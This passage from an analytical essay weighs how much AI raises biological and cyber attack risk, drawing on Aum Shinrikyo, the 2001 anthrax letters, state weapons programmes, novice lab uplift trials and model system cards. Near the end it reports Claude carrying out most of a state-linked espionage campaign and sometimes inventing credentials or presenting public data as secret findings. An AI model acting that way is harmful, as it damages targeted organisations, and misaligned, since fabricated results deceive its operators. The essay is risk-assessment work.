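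This contrast is good evidence that difficulty matters. The same leaders ran both programmes with the same money and the same wish to kill, so a lack of motive can't explain why only one worked.

Bleek calls Aum's biological failure "over determined". The cult probably failed to acquire dangerous material. If it had succeeded, he thinks, it would have struggled with production, then with protecting its own members, and then with delivery. Suppose it had a 10 percent chance at each of these four tasks. Its overall chance of success would have been 1 in 10,000, and perfect help with any single task would have raised that only to 1 in 1,000. Aum looks like a typical failed project in the O-ring model, although Bleek's account of the later tasks is partly a judgement about what would have happened if the cult had acquired the material.

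The four tasks were not independent, however. Yuki and colleagues found that the leaders did most of the key work themselves, which protected the secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. The hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programmes, but it gave power to people badly placed to judge them. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, but lacked practical experience with the kind of organism the cult chose. Fear of being traced also kept the cult away from ordinary suppliers. The single decision to keep everything inside a small circle therefore lowered the chance of success at several tasks at once. A group with better judgement might do better at all of them, which would make Aum's record a poor guide to its chances.

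The need for secrecy also interrupted the work. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police didn't know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It didn't resume biological work until 1992. Yuki and colleagues conclude that even lax police pressure that deters no one can seriously disrupt such a programme.

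Aum kept trying after accidents and failures, and the study warns that a group's failures may be a sign of later success. But retries help only if people notice what went wrong, and the cult often didn't. It moved on to large-scale production without evidence that the earlier work had succeeded, so it repeated this expensive stage without fixing the earlier one, which had probably failed.

### The 2001 letters

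The anthrax letters killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, so no court tested the case against him. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty.

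If the official conclusion is right, Ivins alone killed people with a biological weapon, which an organisation with thousands of members had failed to do. He would have needed no recruits, and he already had training and a place in a specialist laboratory. An outsider would have to obtain the training and the laboratory access separately, but people in jobs like his have both. Multiplying the share of people with the training by the share with laboratory access would therefore underestimate the share who have both.

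The case fits the O-ring model's prediction that actors differ enormously, and it suggests that the right combination of skills and access can matter more than money or the number of people involved. It doesn't show that a lone insider could cause a catastrophe, since five deaths is far below that scale. Nobody knows whether the sender wanted to kill more people.

### State programmes

States have had more time and money than any terrorist group. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, compared four of their programmes with Aum's in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss the book with her. One reviewer wished that it had included a table comparing the programmes, and the discussion contains enough for a rough one:

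| Programme | Staff and management | Secrecy and continuity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Capable scientists, but no unified management | Frequent reorganisation and stop-and-go projects | Weapons that did not satisfy the military |
| Soviet Union | Huge but fragmented, with political interference | Illegal and covert after 1972 | Weapons based on known agents, none on engineered ones |
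| Iraq | Political loyalists replaced professional scientists | Secret and discontinuous | No working weapon |
| South Africa | Free of political control, but the director used resources for personal gain | Secret | Assassination weapons, but none for mass casualties |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Leaders did the key work | Secret, and halted after arrests | No known casualties from biological weapons |

Even the two successful programmes were slow. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute that recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. The recruits spent about five years learning weapons work from experienced weapons scientists. Veterans of the American programme told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. In the abstract of *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she adds that the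 same problems constrain smaller programmes and that secrecy worsens them by restricting the spread of knowledge.

All four states wanted weapons and paid for them, so a lack of motive doesn't easily explain these delays. The delays are the best evidence that a military biological weapon is difficult to make. It is less clear whether a catastrophe requires one. The political scientist Jacques Hymans objects in the roundtable that the book never defines success precisely. He also thinks its evidence implies that killing large numbers of people is easier than producing a weapon an army can use, since an army needs precise targeting and must protect its own troops. He argues that an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town.

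Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that she did define success, in a footnote, as a working weapon that can cause mass casualties. The release was an accident with material still under development, and material alone is not a weapon. Her definition is reasonable, but an accident that could have killed tens of thousands is still relevant to the risk of catastrophe. However, the material came from a state programme with decades of work behind it, so the accident provides little evidence about what a small group could produce.

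Two reviewers also wondered how such a badly run Soviet programme had achieved anything. She answers that some directors and political figures got round the obstacles. If so, good management is not strictly necessary for success. But poor management lowers the chance of success at many tasks and wastes years. A superpower can make up for this with more people and more attempts, but a small group usually can't.

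She adds that the factors together affect a programme more than the sum of their separate effects. The O-ring model implies this for improvements, since doubling the chance of success at each of two tasks quadruples the chance of overall success. It implies the opposite for setbacks. In Kremer's example, halving the chance of success at two tasks cuts the overall chance by 75 percent, which is less than the 100 percent obtained by adding the two separate losses. Five programmes are too few to show which pattern is right.

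Kremer's model also implies that a well-run organisation gives its most important work to its most capable people. Iraq chose staff for loyalty and Aum relied on its inner circle, so neither did this well. The organisations in Benmelech and Berrebi's study of Palestinian suicide bombers apparently did it better, since they sent older and better-educated bombers to more important targets. They did not assign targets at random, so the study can't isolate the effect of ability. But important targets are probably better guarded, so the bombers sent there should have failed more often. They actually failed less often, which suggests that ability helped.

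Those organisations carried out many short attacks, and each one could teach them whom to trust with the next. A secret weapons programme gets much less practice at judging its staff.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from one another. If it is essential, the spread of written instructions, including those from AI, should make less difference than many people fear.

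The main example in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet weapon that an institute designed and a separate plant had to produce. Although the plant had detailed instructions and samples, it took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff closed the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three more years. She argues that some knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. AI-generated advice is only written instruction, and a novice may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

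The practitioners Olvera interviewed compare biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn as apprentices. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get even a basic handling technique right. A protocol may include an instruction to do something "gently", but beginners learn how gently only through experience. Olvera doesn't think this barrier is permanent. Even her most sceptical interviewees expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make such skills transferable.

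This side's evidence has some weak points. The Soviet plant was trying to produce a weapon for a superpower, and a small group might settle for much less. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that former weapons scientists first told her a terrorist could easily make such a weapon, then changed their minds when she asked them to go through every stage. Perhaps they had forgotten real obstacles, but critics of the multiple-stage fallacy would expect the same change of mind, because almost any project seems harder once somebody lists its parts. A reader with laboratory experience called Olvera's essay a slight exaggeration, saying that first-year college training covers some of the skills she describes and that Aum was unusually incompetent.

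In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb, and they conclude that language models can put into words what such projects need to succeed. In their dialogues, three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task.

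Neither piece of evidence quite addresses the disputed point. Accurate guidance is explicit knowledge, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley claims novices can't put into practice. The bomb-maker, Anders Breivik, did carry out difficult practical work, but in chemistry, where Aum also did much better than in biology. His manifesto also recommended biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he could make one. He may not have tried, so this doesn't count as a failed attempt, but his case can't show that skill in chemistry carries over to biology.

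In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October 2026 article for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, and that people learn basic manual techniques within days or weeks. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They accept that expert judgement is hard to acquire and that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure can take years. As evidence that basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter a biological engineering competition each year.

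Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills when they have teachers, working equipment and no need to hide, but not how well a person would do alone and in secret. The argument also depends on the claim that basic skills are enough, which the figures don't establish. Someone competent at each technique may still fail to complete a long series of them, especially if early mistakes are hard to see.

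The two sides are partly talking about different projects. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means a complete weapon, produced at scale and with a tested means of delivery, while Jia and colleagues mean the simplest harmful project. Both could be right if the simplest project needs little expert judgement but rarely causes a catastrophe. Direct tests of novices are more informative than either side's historical examples, and both sides cite a laboratory trial that the next section describes.

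If tacit knowledge stops most people and AI can't supply it, AI adds little risk through laboratory advice. If AI can supply it, as Brent and McKelvey's argument implies, the increase could be large. But if laboratory skill was never much of a barrier, as Jia and colleagues argue, help with it would make little difference, and AI would have to increase the risk in some other way. Their position also makes it harder to attribute the rarity of attacks to the difficulty of laboratory work. If so many people can do the basic work, attacks would have to be rare mostly because of other requirements or because few people want to try.

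### Why few people try

Practitioners give several reasons why even violent people have little use for biological weapons. Olvera reports that attackers can't time or aim a contagious disease, and can't protect their own side without giving the plan away. For almost any practical purpose, a more conventional attack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI may not change this choice much for someone who picks the means most likely to work, because even if it makes them better at biology, it also makes the alternatives easier.

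The essayist Gwern goes further and doubts that most terrorists choose their means to achieve their stated goals. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* cites research by the political scientist Max Abrahms and others, which found that only 4 percent of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 obtained their strategic demands. Groups also change their political aims, fight rivals who share those aims, and carry on after their cause is hopeless. Gwern concludes that members mainly want companionship, status and belonging. A long technical project in a small secret team would offer them little of that.

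*Terrorism Is Not Effective* makes a related argument from casualty numbers. In one large database, only about 35 percent of terrorist attacks injured anybody. Gwern argues that terrorists often put much more preparation into their plots than killing many people requires, so they would behave differently if they wanted to kill as many as possible.

Part of this argument is persuasive. Under the O-ring model, projects with few tasks should succeed fairly often, so if many people wanted to kill on a large scale, we should see many simple attacks with high death tolls. We see few compared with the number of people who could carry them out. A shortage of willing people can explain this, but technical difficulty can't, because simple attacks have few technical requirements.

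The argument is weaker for the actors who matter most. Low casualties may reflect incompetence as well as a lack of interest in killing. Evidence about groups with political demands is a poor guide to a cult that wants to bring on the apocalypse, and a need for companionship can't explain the behaviour of someone who works alone. Aum sought mass death and went to great trouble trying to cause it. Even if such actors are one in a thousand among violent groups, they could account for most of the risk.

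Difficulty and motive also affect each other. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, as saying that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. After his own failures, Asahara suspected that the Americans had exaggerated the ease in order to mislead groups like his. These are only two remarks, but they fit Bunn's and Mueller's view that poor prospects discourage attempts, which would make a shortage of attempts partly a result of difficulty. AI could then increase the number of attempts by making success look more likely, even if it didn't raise the actual chance.

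The cases favour a mixture of the two explanations. Most of the people who could try and don't probably lack the motive. Difficulty better explains why Aum and the weaker state programmes failed despite trying hard.

### What an absence of catastrophes can establish

Statisticians have a simple rule for events that have never happened. Suppose catastrophes occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. So after T years with no event, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the yearly rate is no higher than about

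3 / T

Kaufman notes that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people. If we count 50 years without a catastrophe of this kind, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 percent a year at 95 percent confidence. That is far above most estimates. Righetti's central figures for an epidemic caused by a lone actor were 0.15 percent a year without AI and 1.05 percent with it. The chance of no such event in 50 years would be 93 percent at the lower rate and 59 percent at the higher one. Ruling out the higher rate at the same confidence would take about 290 years without an event, and ruling out the lower one would take 2,000.

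The record is even weaker evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds. If we treat Aum and the 2001 letters as two independent attempts at a catastrophe, their failure is compatible with a success rate as high as 78 percent, since two attempts at that rate would both fail about 5 percent of the time. By the same standard, showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take 299 independent failures. Counting each of Aum's attacks separately would not help much, because the same mistakes probably ruined many of them. The case that a catastrophe is difficult to cause therefore rests on how the attempts went wrong and how long states took, and hardly at all on the number of failures.

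Some attempts may also have gone unnoticed. The authorities missed Aum's first biological attacks in 1990. Police collected samples after a later one but did not have them tested until after the subway attack two years afterwards. Someone who gave up early would leave even less trace, whereas a catastrophe would be hard to miss. The public record therefore probably understates the number of attempts and overstates their success rate.

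The 3/T rule also assumes that the rate stays the same. AI could change both the number of attempts and their chance of success, and it could draw in the people Kaufman worries about, who were never interested in smaller attacks. If we count only the four years since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.75 catastrophes a year on average. Earlier decades can lower that limit only to the extent that AI has left the risk unchanged.

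## What controlled trials show

Past attempts are poor evidence of how much AI helps, because most took place before useful AI models existed. A controlled trial can measure the help directly. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, set both groups the same harmless tasks, and compare the results. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

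*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

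Everyone worked without human help for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were a warm-up in basic handling, three core tasks (A, B and C) and a measurement task. The core tasks used harmless materials to simulate the main laboratory stages of making a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, chose their own supplies from a list that included useless items, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

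Four of the 77 AI users (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 internet users (6.6 percent). Two more successes among the AI users would have put them ahead, so the trial gives no reason to think AI made people worse. But it clearly helped less than most people had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for predictions before the results were known. The median forecast was 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it.

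With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its planners had assumed that 18.8 percent of internet users and 40.4 percent of AI users would finish, and chose the sample size to detect that gap. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 in favour of AI. Even the upper end is below the ten-point gain that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had used as a threshold for serious concern, though that threshold was for a harder project with three months to complete it.

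Earlier bench trials can't fill the gap. Hong and colleagues describe them as rare, and as either very small (ten people or fewer) or short. One example is a Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot that gave employees with no bench experience either an AI reasoning model or the internet alone.

### Single tasks and steps

AI users succeeded more often at four of the five tasks. At core task A, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of internet users, and they finished about six days sooner. The figures were 18 and 12 percent at C, 82 and 78 percent at the warm-up, and 10 and 7 percent at the measurement task. Internet users did slightly better at B, where 18 percent succeeded, compared with 16 percent of AI users. Across all participants, the time saved at A was statistically significant, but none of the differences in success rates was. Among the 128 people who attended at least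 35 sessions, the difference in success at A was also significant, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

The researchers also split the core tasks and the measurement task into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher among AI users. Results within a task depend on each other, because a person who reaches the fourth step has also passed the first three, so an early lead carries through to later steps. To account for this, the researchers modeled how far each person got. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

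When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

A trial can also measure AI's effect on single tasks fairly well and still leave its effect on a long project almost unknown, because the uncertainty compounds with each task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of ten independent tasks, the project would be about 33 times as likely to succeed. At the bottom of the interval it would be 20 times less likely to succeed, and at the top about 15,000 times more likely, provided the tasks were hard enough to leave room for such gains.

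### Testing the product rule

The same people attempted all three core tasks, so their results give a rough test of whether success on each task is independent of success on the others. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisers' summary of the trial, gives the chance of finishing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each. This holds for the plain success rates only if the tasks are independent.

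| | AI group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at A | 69% | 55% |
| Succeeded at B | 16% | 18% |
| Succeeded at C | 18% | 12% |
| A × B × C | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| B × C | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Completed all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Multiplying all three rates predicts two or three completions, but nine people finished. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at A before they could attempt C. Anyone who succeeded at C had therefore already passed A, so the product counts that requirement twice. Multiplying only the rates for B and C predicts just under four completions, which is still less than half the actual number. If success at B had nothing to do with success at C, only about one in 230 trials with these success rates would produce nine or more completions.

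The link is clearest among the internet users. Five of the nine who succeeded at C also succeeded at B, compared with only 14 of the 76 in the whole group. The link was weaker among the AI users, where four of the 14 who succeeded at C also succeeded at B, a result that on its own could easily be chance.

Dropouts might explain some of this, because a person who leaves early fails every remaining task. But all nine finishers were among the 128 people with good attendance. Among those 128, we should expect between four and five completions, and nine or more would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time.

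Most of what remains probably comes from differences between people. When Hong and colleagues tested statistical models on data not used to fit them, the models that gave each participant a personal level of skill predicted results much better than those that treated everyone alike. Scores on a non-verbal reasoning test also predicted success at A. The planners had expected something similar and assumed a moderate correlation between A and C. This raised their forecast for the internet group to 18.8 percent, from the 13 percent given by multiplying their assumed rates for the three tasks.

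Nine completions are a small basis for any conclusion, and the trial's timetable makes the results harder to interpret. Participants chose what to work on, and the tasks opened on different dates. Time spent on B couldn't be spent on C, which should have made success at both less common, so ability at the two tasks may be more closely related than the results suggest. The organisers also supplied what participants needed for C whether or not they had succeeded at B, so the trial couldn't measure how a poor result at one stage can spoil the next in a real project.

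The test supports the view that applying the product rule to average success rates underestimates how often people finish. After accounting for the rule about A, the estimate for three tasks was too low by a factor of a little over two. The error would be larger for a longer project if the same people kept doing well. In the earlier example of 100 skilled actors among 1,000, the factor was about 36 for ten tasks.

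Skill that carries across tasks also affects how much help with one task raises the completion rate. AI users were 25 percent more likely to succeed at A. By the product rule, that alone should have raised their completion rate by 25 percent, but only if the extra people who passed A were as good at B and C as those who would have passed anyway. People who need help with the first task may well be the ones who fail at the next. With only four completions in one group and five in the other, luck could also explain why the gain did not appear.

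### Wrong advice at a computer step

Some people read the trial as proof that AI can't replace tacit knowledge, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the AI users' conversations and lab notebooks. Their analysis, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, focuses on task B, the only one at which AI users did worse.

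The first step of Task B, picking the right components from a list and choosing a method for combining them, needed only a computer. Everything after that was bench work. In the original coding, 60 of the 77 AI users requested supplies, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the bench work.

But many of the 56 had requested several components, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person by what the notebook showed they had used in their last attempt:

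| Stage of task B | AI users remaining | Share passing the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 | |
| Requested supplies | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

The shares multiply to 16 percent because each is conditional on the stage before. The original coding also multiplies to 16 percent but places the difficulty at a different stage, with 93 percent of those who requested supplies getting the computer step right and 21 percent of those succeeding at the bench. In the new coding, the figures are 48 and 41 percent. Judging whether better AI advice would help requires the new figures, even though both codings describe the same 12 successes.

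The 41 percent success rate at the bench step is probably too high for novices in general. People who chose the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench, and the results for B and C suggest that people who are good at one kind of work tend to be good at others. Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate could be "as high as" 41 percent because nobody can know how the others would have done with the right plan.

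They read the conversations and found that the AI models often gave wrong advice at this step. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this, and reported that AI users placed their first requests sooner than internet users but requested the right supplies at a similar rate. So the models may have been no worse than an internet search, but they failed to help with the part of the work that seemed best suited to them.

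Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested supplies had started with a correct plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed B instead of 12. Even with correct plans, the number would have stayed at 12 if everyone who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway. The true figure is probably between 12 and 25, but finding it would require a new trial, because the findings on the 2026 models cover their advice and not what novices do with it.

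The low success rate at C limits how much improvement at B could raise completion of the whole sequence. Only 18 percent of AI users succeeded at C, so even if all AI users had succeeded at B, at most 18 percent could have finished all three tasks, which is still three and a half times the actual rate. After seeing the 2025 results, but before the reanalysis came out, forecasters gave a median prediction that 7 percent of AI users would finish in a 2026 repeat of the trial, rising to 11 percent in 2030.

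One new release can correct an AI model's wrong answer for every beginner who relies on it, but clumsy beginners each have to practise to improve. A success rate that depends on AI advice can therefore go out of date within months, whereas one that depends on practice at the bench may stay accurate for years. METR (2026) points out that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was still running.

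More than half the internet users in the trial managed A alone, although experts had expected it to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. In the dispute over tacit knowledge, this result supports Jia and colleagues, who argue that people pick up basic laboratory skills quickly. The low success rate at C, which both groups attempted after doing A, supports the other side, although nobody has published a similar breakdown of how much of that failure came from bad advice.

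### Tasks done entirely on a computer

AI made a much larger difference in a trial with no bench work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some multiple-choice and others long exercises in coding or design. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Active Site's participants used some of the same models.

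The fourfold gain is relative to a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of the trial, puts accuracy at about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. (These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, which is within the interval.) Novices with AI were still wrong about five times in six. But the gain compounds when a project needs more than one right answer. If it needed two, and they were independent, the chance of getting both right would rise from 0.25 percent to 2.9 percent, nearly twelvefold.

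AI-assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. It does show that an untrained person with AI can produce an expert's answer to some written questions, but not that the person would recognise a wrong one. Recognising a wrong answer matters more in a project where the next stage depends on it.

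The design has other weaknesses. Only ten people, all from outside science and engineering, answered the multiple-choice and other written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, did the coding and design exercises, and most did only one. A few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one set early. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, but they make the exact figure uncertain.

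AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models. In the O-ring model, we might expect a person and an AI together to have at least the q of whichever is better at a task. These novices fell short of that, perhaps because they overruled good answers, asked poor questions or gave up too early. Testing a model alone can therefore overestimate how much it raises a novice's q. Trials with novices can also underestimate how much the model would help people who had learned when to rely on it.

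Active Site's participants had similar trouble. Forty percent of the AI users never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users rated AI as less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. But people who used AI more did no better at A, so more practice with the models might not have helped much.

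Overall, AI helped when its advice was right and the person could act on it. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, nobody had to act on an answer, so a right answer was enough. The difference between computer work and bench work doesn't explain the results as well, because in the bench trial the gain was largest at A, where the work was mostly manual, and absent at B, which depended on a computer step.

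### Planning trials with specialists

Other trials, including some whose results RAND and OpenAI published in 2024, test whether AI helps people plan. According to Hong and colleagues, the public studies of that period mostly dealt with written plans and finding information. The models in them are now several generations old, so the results are not evidence about current AI.

The newest results concern Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2 but has fewer restrictions. The company released it in November 2026 for organisations with approved uses in biomedicine or cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the planning trial from its system card, the report on a new model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes at release. Teams,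 at least one of them made up of subject specialists, had 16 hours to write a research plan for one of two scenarios.

The AI saved participants time. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans written with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the AI. These are judgements, though, not measured times from teams that worked without AI.

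No plan in this or earlier trials scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing loosely relevant work or treating a small variation on existing work as new. It rates the model highly for searching the literature and for computation, but not for deciding which technical details matter.

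In the O-ring model, doing a task faster is different from doing it well. Writing a plan in two days instead of three weeks doesn't raise the chance of success if the plan wouldn't work. The saved time could still help if the team spent it on the remaining tasks, as in Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism, or on writing several plans and keeping the best. But choosing the best plan takes the judgement that the AI model lacked. Specialists may have that judgement, while novices probably don't, which is a reason to expect the time savings to help experts more.

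The previous two models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could not replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences and no improvement on several of those weaknesses. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross the line either, but complains that nobody has said what score would. He also doubts that this kind of trial would detect it if someone found a way to overcome the models' failings. His concern is reasonable if poor judgement is the bottleneck, because steady gains in other skills would change little until judgement improved, and would then all take effect at once.

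### Requirements outside the trials

No trial has tested a whole project. Active Site gave participants supplies and a laboratory, so its trial did not test whether they could arrange these themselves. It also simplified some tasks, particularly B, and did not ask participants to combine the results of one task with the next. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a laboratory or carried out a complete project on their own.

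Participants also didn't have to work in secret, so they could fail repeatedly, as many did, and lose only time. In the earlier calculation, which allowed up to three tries at each of ten tasks, a one-in-five risk that each failure would end the project cut the chance of finishing by more than two thirds. If lab work is similar, people who must work in secret would finish less often than the trial's participants. The trial can't show how much less often, or whether AI would reduce the risk by making failures rarer. At A, AI did reduce the number of attempts that successful participants typically needed, from four to three.

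The participants in these trials came for pay and experience and did not want to do harm. In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 still left early or missed too many sessions, so persisting for eight weeks was in effect another requirement, with a q of about 0.84 under comfortable conditions. A determined attacker might persist longer than a paid student and could take more than eight weeks, while someone in a disturbed state of mind might give up sooner. The completion rate of 5 or 7 percent comes from people who chose to spend a summer in a laboratory, so we can't simply multiply it by the share of people who want to attack.

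The most important omission from these trials may be experts doing lab work. If a few skilled actors account for most successes, as the model implies when a project has many hard tasks, then a trial of beginners measures the effect of AI on the people least likely to succeed. METR considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, original research has no fixed standard of success, and the work would need closer supervision because the knowledge could be dangerous. Specialists do take part in trials that test planning, but those trials end once the plan is written.

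METR also warns that trials may underestimate AI's help, since people are still learning to use it and easier tools may be built. Leaving out other requirements can make trials overstate the effect on risk, because an improvement in laboratory success matters less if something else stops most projects. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to weigh all these factors. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their estimate would rise to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of AI users finished, compared with 5 percent of internet users.

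The forecasters thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would slightly more than double the risk. That would happen if about a third of the risk rose in proportion to what novices can do and the rest, from experts, states and accidents, stayed the same. They put the risk at 1.3 percent if half the participants in a trial finished, which implies nearly the same share. They may not have reasoned this way, and they had overestimated both groups in the first trial. But they answered as if laboratory skill were one requirement among several, and one that many of the most likely causes of an outbreak already meet.

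## What observed misuse and developers' assessments show

Controlled trials study volunteers working on harmless tasks. AI companies also see some of the people who use their products to do harm, and their reports show which requirements AI already meets for these people. Most reported cases are computer crimes. AI should help more with these than with almost anything else, because nearly every task takes place on a computer, one tool can assist with all of them, and a failed step often shows up within seconds.

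In 2025 a criminal used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help steal data from at least 17 organisations, then demanded money from them. People still directed that operation, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more automated one, which the company detected that September. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state tried to break into about thirty companies and government agencies and succeeded against a few. Its members chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

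If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many campaigns, provided staff time was the limiting factor. AI can therefore increase the number of successful attacks even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. AI may also have improved this group's chances against each target, but nobody has published how often the group succeeded without it.

During the campaign, Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such mistakes often do little to hinder computer crime, since a made-up password fails the first time someone tries it.

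### Whether orchestration has replaced skill

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The median account used AI for 16 different techniques, a range that five years earlier might have suggested a well-resourced operation. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

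They conclude that the line between low-risk and high-risk actors is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". They use "orchestration" to mean setting up AI agents to carry out a whole sequence of attack steps and choose the next one with little human help.

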